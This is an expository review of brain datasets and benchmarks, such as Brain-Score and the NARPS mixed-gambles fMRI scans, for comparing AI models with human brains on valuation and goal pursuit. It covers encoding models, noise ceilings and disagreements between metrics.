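# Brain recordings for comparing AI models with humans on valuation and goal pursuit: what exists and what is missing

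## How models are compared with brains, and what valuation adds

Since about 2014, researchers have compared artificial neural networks with brains by asking how well the activity inside a network predicts the activity of a brain that is dealing with the same material. For vision and language this is now routine. Laboratories have published large sets of recordings, and public leaderboards rank networks on them. The best known, Brain-Score, started with still images and later took in language, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) recounts. Two other capacities have fared differently. Valuation is the process by which a brain or a model assigns worth to options, outcomes or states and uses it to choose. Goal pursuit means selecting and adjusting a series of actions to bring about a wanted outcome. For these there are many recordings but, it seems, no comparable leaderboard in general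 use. (Absence is hard to prove, and a small benchmark kept by one laboratory could easily go unnoticed.)

Research on training AI models with brain signals is also stronger on perception than on valuation. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, rates the available research as medium for perception, low for valuation and very low for "execution", meaning the coordination of complex tasks. These ratings are the judgement of one author from a neurotechnology company.

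The gap matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. If networks and brains shared some of the mechanisms of motivation, what neuroscience has learned about wanting might help predict what a network will pursue. Establishing that they share these mechanisms would require data on motivation, which recordings of people looking at photographs don't provide.

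Current comparisons of AI models with brains on valuation rely heavily on analogy. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe, a small network that reads one quantity off another network's activity, to estimate from a language model's internal state whether its answer would turn out correct. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the units. When they silenced the top 1% in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Silencing as many random units lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They named the top units "value neurons", with "value" meaning the probability of a right answer, and gave the name "dopamine neurons" to others that follow jumps in this estimated probability. Xu and colleagues call the silencing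 evidence preliminary and state that the names are analogies with neuroscience. Testing whether the units behave like anything in a human reward system would require comparing their activity with brain recordings.

### Encoding models and representational similarity

The standard tool for that comparison is the encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's internal activity. A useful illustration is the dataset in *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026), for which four people each viewed up to 4,320 photographs of objects, nearly all of them three times, over 33 to 36 sessions of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks brain activity through blood oxygen, at a scale of millimetres and seconds. Its unit of measurement is the voxel, which in this dataset is a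 cube two millimetres across.

To compare an image-recognition network with these four brains, researchers can run the same photographs through the network and record the activity of one layer, which gives a list of, say, a thousand numbers for each photograph. Using most of the photographs, they then fit a separate regression for each voxel that predicts its response from those numbers, usually with a penalty that keeps the thousand weights small. The network itself does not change. They use the fitted weights to predict the voxel's response to the remaining photographs and measure how closely the predictions match the recordings. These photographs must be kept out of the fitting because a regression with a thousand weights can reproduce much of the noise in the data it was fitted to.

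Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write the brain alignment score as an average over voxels, S = (1/m) Σ Sᵢ/NCᵢ, where Sᵢ is the agreement between model and brain for voxel i, most often a correlation, and NCᵢ is the best agreement that noise in the recordings would allow. According to Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, if an encoding model predicts activity in some part of the brain, one may conclude that some of the information in the features is also encoded there. But *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites earlier work in which vastly different architectures reached similar alignment. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network computes as the brain does, and it is no evidence that the network is safe or well-intentioned.

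The method can also be applied to people performing active tasks. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* fitted encoding models to recordings of people watching films and of people navigating, and held out the last run of each session for testing. The navigation models included 28,101 features in addition to the 16 that described what was in view, which gives some idea of how much more there is to account for when a person is performing a task.

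Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without first fitting a regression for each voxel or deciding which unit corresponds to which voxel. The researcher measures how much the brain's activity patterns differ for every pair of stimuli and records the differences in a table. A second table does the same for the network's activity, and the score is how closely the two tables agree. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* used this method with fMRI, explaining the brain's table with the tables of the three best-predicting networks. It also compared participants with one another to set bounds on the score a network could be expected to reach. The lower bound came from predicting one person's table from the average of everyone else's, and the upper bound came from including that person in the average.

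### The noise ceiling

A voxel does not respond identically when the same photograph appears twice. Let s² be the variance, across stimuli, of the part of the response that repeats, and σ² the variance of the part that changes from one showing to the next. Averaging over n showings leaves s² as it is and cuts the noise to σ²/n. A perfect model would predict all of the first and none of the second, so the largest share of variance that any model can explain is

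s² / (s² + σ²/n).

St-Laurent and colleagues use the same expression, with s²/σ² written as a squared signal-to-noise ratio. If s²/σ² is 0.09, the ceiling is 8% for one showing of each picture, 21% for three and 47% for ten. A network that captured exactly half of the repeatable signal would explain about 4%, 11% or 24% of the variance, respectively, and without the ceiling these could be mistaken for the scores of three different networks.

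Some researchers state the ceiling as a correlation, which is the square root of the share of variance. In this example, the correlations are 0.29, 0.46 and 0.69. Mixing the two scales produces wrong scores, and Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often do this. If a network's predictions correlate at 0.40 with the average of three showings, it reaches 87% of the correlation ceiling of 0.46. It explains 0.16 of the variance out of a possible 0.21, or 75%. Dividing the correlation by the variance ceiling would wrongly give a score of nearly 190%.

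Since s² can't be observed directly, researchers usually estimate σ² from the spread of responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus, then subtract σ²/n from the variance of the averaged responses. This method requires repeats. It also assumes that the brain's response is stationary, meaning the same on each repetition apart from noise, as *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains. Maier and colleagues show that the usual estimators come out too low if a person's internal state shifts between repeats, though for averaged responses the error shrinks as the number of repeats grows. Stationarity is already harder to assume for stories, because hearing one a second time is a different experience. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* therefore estimated its ceiling from the agreement between different listeners.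 Stationarity is even harder to assume for valuation, since each outcome can change what the next one is worth.

### Subjective value and the prediction error

Valuation experiments study the subjective value of an option, which is its worth to one person at one time. Researchers have to infer this value from the person's behavior, whereas in a vision experiment they know what was on the screen. Someone who picks an apple over 50 cents but prefers a dollar to the apple values it somewhere between the two amounts. Auctions can narrow the range. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, a person states the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter draws a random price. If the price does not exceed the bid, the person buys the item at that price, so an honest bid is the best strategy.

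The theory behind this, set out by Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) in *The valuation system*, is that a chooser places every alternative on one common scale and takes the one with the highest value. They acknowledge well-studied anomalies in human choice, but the theory has guided most of the experiments. Their review also guarded against circular reasoning, a problem that any comparison of models with brains will face. It counted one outcome as more valuable than another only where people's preferences supported this, and excluded cases where the experimenters had inferred the value from the brain response itself. One such experiment took activity in the striatum as a sign that a face was rewarding to look at, so it cannot also be used as evidence that activity in the striatum reflects value.

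Values also change with experience, and the simplest account of how goes back to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, describe as the origin of later learning algorithms. Write Q for the reward that a chooser expects from an option and r for the reward that arrives. The reward prediction error δ is the difference, and a learning rate α between 0 and 1 sets how much of it goes into the new expectation:

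δ = r − Q, then Q ← Q + αδ.

Suppose a person expects 0.40 from the left-hand button, where a coin counts as 1 and nothing as 0, and α is 0.2. They press it and get a coin. The prediction error δ is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so the expectation rises to 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52. If no coin had come, δ would have been −0.40 and the expectation would have dropped to 0.32.

Pursuing a goal takes several steps, and the reward may come only at the end. The temporal-difference version of the rule handles this by counting the reward expected from the next state as well as any immediate reward: δ = r + γV(next) − V(current), where r is the immediate reward, V is the reward expected from a state onwards and γ discounts future reward. A step that raises the expected reward can therefore give a positive δ before any reward arrives. The "dopamine neurons" of Xu and colleagues follow δ, with a correct final answer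 as the reward.

Q and α cannot be observed directly, so researchers find the α with which the rule best predicts a person's choices, use the rule to compute Q and δ for each of that person's trials, and look for places in the brain where activity rises and falls with either value. This analysis has the form of an encoding model, with one or two hand-made features instead of a thousand taken from a network. But such studies usually report where the relation is statistically significant and seldom report how well it predicts held-out recordings, so their results do not provide a score against which a network could be compared.

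### The valuation regions

Four parts of the brain recur in this work. Subramanian and colleagues recount that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a way that resembles δ. The ventral striatum, deep in the forebrain, receives input from these neurons, and its fMRI signal correlates with both prediction errors and subjective value. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, seems to represent the value of many kinds of options and outcomes. In the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, the firing of single neurons in monkeys has varied with the value of particular goods, such as one flavour of juice.

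The broadest test of this picture in humans is still the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues, which covers 206 fMRI studies and 3,857 participants. Of the 200 studies that found more activity for more valuable outcomes somewhere in the brain, 42% reported a peak within 10 millimetres of the same point in the left striatum, and 23.5% reported one near a single point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These percentages measure how often the studies agreed on location, not how strong the effect was. Both regions responded when people made a decision and when they received the outcome, for money as well as for rewards such as food.

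Studies also often reported activity in the anterior insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, but it rose with value in some studies and fell in others. Bartra and colleagues suggest that these regions respond to salience, meaning how important something is, whether good or bad. An experiment that offers only gains cannot distinguish salience from value, because a large gain is both more valuable and more arousing than a small one. Including losses can separate them, because as a loss grows, a value signal should fall and a salience signal should rise. A model that aligns well with "reward-related" activity in a gains-only dataset could therefore be matching only salience.

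There are other reasons to treat the map with some caution. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that pooling very different tasks and goods may distort the set of regions that appears. They confined their own meta-analysis to the auction described above. A single scale of value, like the single reward number in a standard learning algorithm, may also be too simple. Subramanian and colleagues describe an experiment in which flashes of light taught songbirds to avoid a place but did not change their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not their choice of place.

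### Choices, recordings and benchmarks

Bartra and colleagues pooled 3,933 published coordinates, which can't be used to score a network. Confusion about what exists for valuation often comes from treating data on choices, brain recordings made during choices, and benchmarks as the same thing.

Choice data record what each person was offered, what they chose and what they received. They are inexpensive to collect, and a network can be tested on how well it predicts them. But two systems can make the same choices through different internal processes, so predicting choices well does not show that a network's internal activity resembles the brain's.

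Some studies also record brain activity while people make choices. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) scanned 17 people during 201 trials each of a gambling-like task, and found that activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors. Seventeen is also the median number of participants in the studies of the meta-analysis. Together, the 17 people completed 3,417 trials, while a single participant who finished the photograph experiment of St-Laurent and colleagues completed 12,780. The two designs served different purposes. The 201 trials per person were enough to test a hypothesis about the striatum, but fitting a thousand weights per voxel would require more data.

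A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed metric and a ceiling, on which anyone can score any model in the same way. Public recordings alone are not a benchmark, because two laboratories using the same scans may choose different voxels, hold out different trials and estimate the ceiling differently. Their scores then can't be compared to tell which network is closer to the brain. Brain-Score fixed these choices in advance for vision and language.

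## Brain-Score and the vision and language recordings behind it

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT and has been running since late 2018. Researchers upload vision and language models to see how closely the models match brain activity and human choices. MIT Quest, which develops the platform with the Swiss university EPFL, says it uses dozens of experimental datasets.

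In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) explain why the field needed Brain-Score. To show that a new network was closer to the brain than older ones, a modeller had to find the relevant recordings, get access to them and work out how the experimenters had analysed them. Most modellers picked a narrower question instead, so the field accumulated models that had each been tested on a small part of the problem. Brain-Score shifts this work to whoever adds an experiment to the platform, who has to do it only once.

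### From an experiment to a benchmark

According to Brain-Score's *Benchmark Tutorial*, a contributor adding an experiment first puts the stimuli and measurements into standard formats, along with details such as each electrode's position. Neural data usually go into a three-dimensional array, with axes for stimulus presentations, recording sites and time bins. Behavioral data have one choice per presentation. The tutorial's behavioral example has 1,600 images and 179,660 choices, each between two object names.

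The person who contributes a benchmark to Brain-Score doesn't have to be the one who ran the experiment. Schrimpf and colleagues report that a lack of data was not their most pressing problem. They asked laboratories to share recordings, many agreed, and modellers then built the benchmarks. This is mildly encouraging for valuation, where plenty of recordings exist but nobody has built benchmarks from them.

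Next, the contributor writes code that reruns the experiment on a model. The code specifies the task, the images, their size in the visual field and the number of repeats, then applies one metric and one estimate of the noise ceiling. It also sets smaller details, such as the time window for averaging firing rates. In effect, each benchmark preserves the analysis that the original experimenters thought was right, including any mistakes.

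The contributor also decides whether to release the data. If the data stay private, the platform can still score models on them, but nobody can download them and train a network to fit them. Schrimpf and colleagues list other protections against overfitting, such as limiting how often a submitter sees a test score and steadily adding new experiments. Finally, they suggest that if a model one day fits every benchmark and also does well on the newest one, it may have "overfit" the whole domain, and the field can declare success.

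Before a new benchmark goes public, the maintainers run all the existing models on it. A laboratory that contributes one experiment therefore gets a comparison of every model on the platform, which is a decent incentive to contribute.

### One model from submission to score

Every model on Brain-Score uses the same software interface, so the same benchmark code works for both a commercial image classifier and a hand-built model of the visual cortex. Schrimpf and colleagues require a vision model to take in pixels, to consist of artificial neurons whose layers correspond to named brain regions, and to be able to attempt the tasks that the human or animal subjects performed.

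For Brain-Score, a researcher who has trained a network to recognise objects states how many degrees of the visual field its input covers and which layer stands for each of four areas on the brain's object-recognition pathway: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), from early to late. BERG's *brainscore vision*, the documentation of a tool that reuses these models, describes the layer named for each area as the one that best predicts activity there. Language models also need layers matched to the brain, and the example in Brain-Score's *New Model Tutorial* assigns one layer of a small GPT-2 model to the brain's "language system" as a whole.

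She then uploads the model as a zip file or proposes it as a change to the public code. Brain-Score's *Submission System* describes the next steps. If the model passes automatic tests, it is added to the codebase and a scoring job starts on a computing cluster at MIT. For a benchmark on IT, the software rescales the images to the size at which the monkeys saw them, runs them through the network and records the activity of the layer she named. It then fits and tests an encoding model that predicts activity at the recording sites from that layer's activity, often using partial least squares, a regression that first compresses the layer's many units into a few dimensions. The result goes into a database, and she gets an email.

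In an older example in Brain-Score's code repository, a model has a raw score of 0.225 on a public set of IT recordings, against a ceiling of 0.816, and the platform reports 0.076. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling gives 0.276, and squaring that gives 0.076. The raw score and the ceiling are therefore probably correlations, and the reported score the share of the explainable variance that the model captures. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* says only that a score of 1 means a match at ceiling level, which is true with or without the squaring. Comparing 0.076 with a normalised correlation from a published paper would understate the model's result by a factor of more than three.

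Finally, the platform averages a model's benchmark scores within each brain region, then averages the regional scores to get a neural score. It ranks models on its leaderboard by the mean of their neural and behavioral scores.

### The recordings

The first neural benchmarks on Brain-Score all used recordings from electrodes in monkeys. Schrimpf and colleagues chose these recordings because electrodes give the most direct measurements, and they cite evidence that the human pathway for object recognition is nearly identical to the monkey one. The behavioral benchmarks came from people who saw an object and then picked the matching one from two or more options. In 2020 the platform had six benchmarks, with 23 more in preparation.

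The monkey datasets have since become very large. The THINGS Ventral Spiking Dataset has recordings from 1,024 sites in each of two macaques, which saw 22,248 pictures from 1,854 object categories. It also has a test set of 100 pictures, each shown 30 times. These figures come from *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), which presents a Stanford laboratory's framework for comparing models with brains and human behavior. If s²/σ² were 0.09, as in the earlier example, increasing the number of showings from three to 30 would raise the ceiling on explained variance from 21% to 73%.

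For human vision, the best-known resource is the Natural Scenes Dataset, recorded in a 7-tesla scanner, which has more than twice the field strength of an ordinary research scanner. It is usually described as covering eight people who each came for up to 40 sessions and saw about 10,000 photographs three times, or about 30,000 trials for someone who finished. About 1,000 of the photographs are shared between participants, and BBScore uses these shared images from four of the eight people. Each person's remaining photographs were shown only to them, which increases the variety of images in the dataset without making anyone's sessions longer.

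The main language datasets have similarly few participants. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari describe one in which eight people listened to 27 autobiographical stories from a podcast, a little over six hours of speech. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) uses two others. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words per second. In the other, six people read and listened to the same 11 podcast stories. Merlin and Toneva count both among the public datasets with the most data per person, although the *Harry Potter* scans last only about 40 minutes.

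| Dataset | Participants | Stimuli | Amount per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS Ventral Spiking Dataset | 2 macaques | Photographs of objects | 22,248 pictures, plus 100 test pictures shown 30 times |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 people | Photographs of everyday scenes | About 10,000 pictures shown 3 times |
| BOLD Moments | 10 people | 3-second videos | 1,000 videos shown 3 times and 102 shown 10 times, about 3.4 hours |
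| Podcast stories, listening | 8 people | 27 stories, 78,893 words | About 370 minutes |
| Podcast stories, reading and listening | 6 people | 11 stories | 4,028 brain images for reading and 4,028 for listening |
| *Harry Potter* | 8 people | One chapter, word by word | 1,211 brain images, about 40 minutes |

All of these datasets are deep (many trials from few people) rather than wide (few trials from many people). Depth suits encoding models because researchers fit a separate regression for each person, and data from one person does little to help fit another's voxels. Some recent work does pool data across people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people to build a single network that predicts brain responses to video, sound and speech. That averages only about an hour and a half per person,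 but the combined data let the network predict responses in people it was not trained on. No dataset on this scale exists for valuation.

### Which domains the platforms cover

No major platform appears to cover reward or value. Brain-Score's stated scope is "domains such as vision and language", and MIT Quest, whose list of research using the platform runs to August 2026, names the same two. In February 2026, BBScore's full list of benchmarks contained the Natural Scenes Dataset, the macaque recordings, BOLD Moments, the 27 podcast stories, human judgements about simulated physics, action classification in video and a set of synthetic gratings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* recounts how the Algonauts challenge, a recurring competition to predict fMRI responses, has moved from still images to films with sound. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*,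 Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared more than 600 models on eight neural datasets, all of which cover only vision.

This evidence fairly strongly suggests that, as of late 2026, none of these platforms offers a benchmark that scores AI models on how well they match human or monkey brain activity during choices about reward. Brain-Score places new benchmarks in an experimental pool before moving them to the main one, so a reward benchmark could be there unannounced. A small benchmark could also exist elsewhere.

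Brain-Score holds a lot of data on choices, but they are choices with a correct answer, such as whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. A choice between an apple and 50 cents has no answer that is right for everyone. The standard format for behavioral data could store such a choice almost unchanged, so software isn't the obstacle to including it.

Schrimpf and colleagues proposed five conditions that a domain should meet before anyone builds such a platform for it. The inputs must be clearly defined, and so must the resulting behavior. Researchers must have a reasonable idea of which brain areas are involved. Some neural and behavioral data must exist, along with easy ways to collect more. Finally, there must be early models that take the input, produce some of the behavior, have parts that correspond to brain areas, and predict a non-trivial portion of the data.

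Valuation perhaps meets half of these conditions. Choices are a clear output, the valuation regions are fairly well established, and recordings exist, though collecting more is slow. It is doubtful that valuation meets the fifth condition. The learning rule in the previous section predicts choices and some brain activity, but it is an equation with one fitted number and has no layers to assign to the striatum or the orbitofrontal cortex. Large networks have layers, but nobody has established which, if any, should correspond to which valuation region. The first condition is the hardest to meet. In vision, the pixels of a photograph are the whole input, but the same gamble on the same screen may be worth different amounts to two people, or to one person before and after a large loss.

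### What a fixed stimulus makes easy

Brain-Score works in large part because a photograph can be stored and reused unchanged. An experimenter can show it to people and monkeys, and years later someone else can run the same photograph through a network that didn't exist when the recordings were made. A person's or network's response to one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next, so the original recordings remain a fair test for every later model.

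Choices about reward often lack this property. In a learning task, a model that picks the left button where the person picked the right one will receive a different reward, and its reward predictions should then differ from the person's. After a few trials, the model's choices and rewards no longer match those of anyone whose brain was recorded. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the person's choices and rewards, but then they are no longer testing what the model would have done.

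The repeats needed for a noise ceiling are also easy to collect in vision studies. BOLD Moments showed each video either three or ten times, in random order over four sessions. The large podcast dataset repeats only one test story, which participants heard in each of the five sessions.

Because all subjects see the same pictures, researchers can also compare one brain directly with another. BBScore includes benchmarks with no AI model, which test how well activity in one monkey's V1 predicts activity in the other monkey's V1. The result shows how similar two members of a species are, which is arguably a fairer target for a network than perfect prediction. This comparison requires trials that match across individuals. In a valuation experiment, trials may not match even when two people receive identical offers, because one may love the item and the other may find it disgusting.

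### Metrics that disagree

Critics of these leaderboards have mostly accepted the recordings and questioned what the scores mean. Different ways of measuring similarity to the brain rank models differently. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined 80 vision models that had scores on all 69 metrics, most of which came from Brain-Score. The average correlation between metrics was only 0.198, and some pairs of neural and behavioral metrics were negatively correlated.

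Averaging behavioral and neural scores with equal weight did not give them equal influence on the overall ranking. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioral scores explained 95% of the variance in the ranking, while neural scores explained 33% (the two overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100%). This happened because the best behavioral scores were higher, at around 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the best neural scores, and the two sets of scores were spread differently. The two models at the top of the leaderboard ranked only 71st and 75th on their match to neural data.

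Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives. Rescaling each metric to the same mean and spread before averaging gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original, but a model's score then changes whenever someone submits another model. Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics avoids mixing scales but discards how far apart the models are, and this ranking correlated with the original at only 0.47. They describe the changes in order as arguably not dramatic, but a correlation of 0.47 looks like a fairly dramatic change for a leaderboard, particularly if other researchers then study what the high-ranking models have in common.

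Schrimpf and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They called equal weighting a neutral choice for want of a better one, and wanted the field to use the platform to debate the weights. The platform also shows each benchmark's score, so nobody has to rely on the average. Ahlert and colleagues don't conclude that the metrics are broken. If each metric is sound, low correlations mean that resemblance to human perception has several dimensions, which a single number hides.

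A benchmark for valuation should therefore score choices and brain activity separately. Choice data are far cheaper to collect, so they would probably make up most of a new platform's data at first. If the platform averaged all its scores together, a model could then rank first by predicting people's choices, regardless of how well its internal activity matched brain recordings.

### Models that tie

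A more recent criticism is that leaderboard scores don't distinguish good models from one another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested 47 vision models on BOLD Moments, across 19 regions of the visual cortex. The researchers repeatedly resampled the ten participants and recalculated the top model's average score to find the range that contained 95% of the results. They treated any model whose average fell within that range as tied with the best. Most regions had several such models, trained on tasks as different as predicting missing parts of videos, matching images with captions and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

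The researchers then added a second test. For V1, for example, they measured how well one person's activity there matched another person's activity in each of 19 regions, including V1. The resulting 19 numbers are V1's alignment pattern, which was very similar across pairs of people. A network layer that supposedly resembles V1 should produce a similar pattern when compared with the same 19 regions. None of the models reproduced these patterns as well as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which scored highest on the conventional measures, did poorly on the patterns of most regions.

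This can happen, for example, when a layer predicts V1 well and much later regions about equally well. Such a layer contains information useful for predicting V1, but V1 itself does not match the later regions that closely. *Only Brains Align with Brains* therefore distinguishes networks that are good tools for predicting brain activity from networks that are good models of how the brain works, and argues that ordinary alignment scores may be enough to identify only the first kind.

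The models tie partly because there were only ten people to resample, which makes the range around the top score wide. A larger group would separate some of them. But under the regression measure, the best models also predicted a person's brain activity about as well as another person's brain did, or better. By that standard there is little room left for improvement, although a stricter reference, the average of the other nine brains, scored substantially higher. Larger networks may not help either. In 2018 *Brain-Score*, the preprint that introduced the platform, reported that the link between a network's accuracy at recognising objects and its match to the brain weakened at around 70% accuracy, and Gokce and colleagues found that the gains from further pretraining level off.

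There are two possible defenses of Brain-Score, but neither supports the claim that a high score shows a shared mechanism, which is the claim that matters for anyone hoping to learn about an AI model's goals from brain recordings. The first is that a benchmark that can't separate models can be improved. Schrimpf and colleagues say they prioritize experiments that best differentiate between models, and a test of patterns across regions could join the platform like any other. The second is that prediction can be useful without understanding. Schrimpf and colleagues point to studies in which researchers used networks to design images that drove chosen neurons in the visual system, which works whether or not the network computes as the brain does.

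A valuation benchmark could include this test from the start if its recordings covered many regions in the same people. It would need finer subdivisions of the four valuation regions, or recordings from the rest of the brain as well, because a correlation across only four regions is close to meaningless.

### Scores without the brain

The newest objection comes from *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), which describes training a language model to make its internal activity resemble fMRI recordings of people processing 627 sentences. Models trained on control targets, which had been shuffled or randomised to remove the brain content, still reached 83–92% of the brain-aligned model's score. Most of the apparent resemblance therefore did not depend on brain activity. Training on the real recordings also brought no detectable gain on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge.

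Merlin and Toneva reached a more favourable conclusion by training language models to become worse at predicting brain activity while keeping their ability to predict text. They compared these models with others that went through the same training with the brain images in scrambled order. On more than 200 language tasks, the models that had lost their match to the brain did worse overall. However, the effect fell just short of statistical significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* data, and GPT-2 gave inconsistent results with the podcast data.

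Both findings can be true. The null result in *The Score Is Not the Structure* is limited to one dataset, one measure of similarity and one test of grammar, while Merlin and Toneva tested a much wider range of abilities. Removing information that brains and language models share might well damage a model even if adding more of it from a small set of scans doesn't help. Both results are interpretable only because the researchers ran controls that broke the link between stimulus and brain.

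Brain-Score could include such controls when it runs every existing model on a new benchmark. For valuation, they would need to be stricter than a shuffle, because brain activity during a gamble also varies with the size of the stake, the button the person pressed and how long they took to decide. A benchmark could publish the score obtained from these three variables alone. If a language model scored no higher, its score would not be evidence about value.

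## The mixed-gambles brain scans and other human reward datasets

Among the openly shared recordings of people making choices about reward, the scans from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS) are probably the most similar to a vision dataset. Participants accepted or rejected gambles from a fixed set. Their answers didn't affect which gambles came next, and they didn't learn any gamble's outcome during the scan, so an AI model could be given the same offers whatever it chose.

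*fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes brain scans of 108 healthy adults with an average age of about 25. The researchers collected the scans to find out how much the results of an fMRI study depend on who analyses it. They did not design the dataset for comparing brains with neural networks, which limits its use for that purpose.

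### The gambles

Each participant did four scanner runs of 64 trials, which took about 30 minutes in total. On every trial the screen showed one amount to win and one amount to lose, each with a 50% chance. Participants had four seconds to choose between "strongly accept", "weakly accept", "weakly reject" and "strongly reject", and a new gamble appeared about every seven seconds.

The task had two versions, with 54 people in each. In both, losses ran from 5 to 20 Israeli shekels in steps of one. Gains took the same values in the "equal range" version and ran from 10 to 40 shekels in steps of two in the "equal indifference" version. Each version therefore paired 16 gains with 16 losses to make 256 gambles, and each participant saw every gamble in their version exactly once.

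Participants received 20 shekels in cash beforehand. At the end, a lottery picked one of the 256 trials, and if the participant had accepted that gamble, they played it for real money. Because any trial could be picked, participants had reason to answer each one honestly.

The task comes from a 2007 experiment on 16 people, whose scans Poldrack, Trepel and colleagues (2011) released as *Mixed-gambles task*. In that experiment, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum rose with the possible gain and fell more steeply with the possible loss. This suggested that one system handles both gains and losses. Other researchers thought that losses also engage regions linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala, and reported two patients with amygdala damage who showed no special aversion to losses. The two sides had used different grids of gains and losses, so NARPS included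 both grids.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues excluded 11 of the 119 people who completed the experiment, five of them because their choices did not depend significantly on both the gains and the losses. This is a sensible check that people understood the task, but it also removes anyone who understood it and chose in some other way. One participant who stayed in the dataset seems to have had the accept and reject buttons the wrong way round. Anyone scoring models on the choices would have to decide how to handle this person's data.

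### From a gamble to a subjective value

The simplest model of these choices gives losses more weight than gains. If G is the possible gain, L the possible loss and λ the chooser's loss-aversion weight, the subjective value of a gamble is

V = ½G − ½λL.

Someone with λ = 2, roughly the typical value in earlier studies, should accept a gamble that pays 28 shekels or costs 7, because V is 14 − 7 = 7 shekels. Someone with λ = 4 should be indifferent to the same gamble, because V is 14 − 14 = 0. A model may therefore have to predict quite different brain signals for the two of them.

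Researchers estimate λ from choices, for example by fitting a logistic regression in which each extra shekel of gain raises the log-odds of accepting a gamble by b₁ and each extra shekel of loss lowers them by b₂. The ratio b₂/b₁ is then λ, so if b₁ = 0.15 and b₂ = 0.30, λ is 2. This regression leaves out other features of prospect theory, the standard account of risky choice, such as the declining value of each additional shekel. Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is as general as textbooks suggest.

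For someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), the equal indifference grid has 120 gambles with positive value, 120 with negative value and 16 with zero value. The equal range grid has only 30 with positive value, 220 with negative value and six with zero value, so a typical participant in that version would reject most of the gambles.

The larger difficulty in comparing AI models with these brain scans is that each gamble consists of two numbers. A language model that reads "win 28 or lose 7" will probably represent both numbers somewhere in its activity, whether or not it does anything that resembles valuing the gamble. An encoding model can then combine them with whatever λ best fits the participant, so the language model would score well just by representing the numbers. Its score would be evidence about valuation only if it beat that of a regression given only G and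 L, and such a simple task may leave little else to predict.

### Seventy teams, one set of scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues gave the scans to 70 research teams, 69 of which had published fMRI work. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses using its laboratory's usual analysis and give a yes-or-no answer for each.

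| Hypothesis | Version | Teams answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity rises with gains | Equal indifference | 37.1% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity rises with gains | Equal range | 21.4% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with gains | Equal indifference | 22.9% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with gains | Equal range | 32.9% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity falls as losses grow | Equal indifference | 84.3% |
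| Ventromedial prefrontal activity falls as losses grow | Equal range | 32.9% |
| Amygdala activity rises with losses | Equal indifference | 5.7% |
| Amygdala activity rises with losses | Equal range | 5.7% |
| Amygdala response to losses is greater in the equal range version | Both | 5.7% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. The teams were close to unanimous about the amygdala and mostly agreed on one effect of losses. On the other five hypotheses, between a fifth and two-fifths of teams said yes. One of those five was that the ventral striatum responds to gains, which is one of the most standard findings in the field.

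Researchers who had not analysed the data overestimated how many teams would say yes. The final prices in their prediction market implied an average of 69% of teams, but the actual average was about 28%.

No two teams used the same analysis. Teams with smoother statistical maps tended to report more effects, and there was weaker evidence that the choice of software mattered. For the effect of gains in the equal indifference version, seven teams produced maps opposite to those of the main group. Four of them had not properly separated the size of the gain from the general effect of doing the task. Because value regions tend to become less active during tasks, this error reversed their results.

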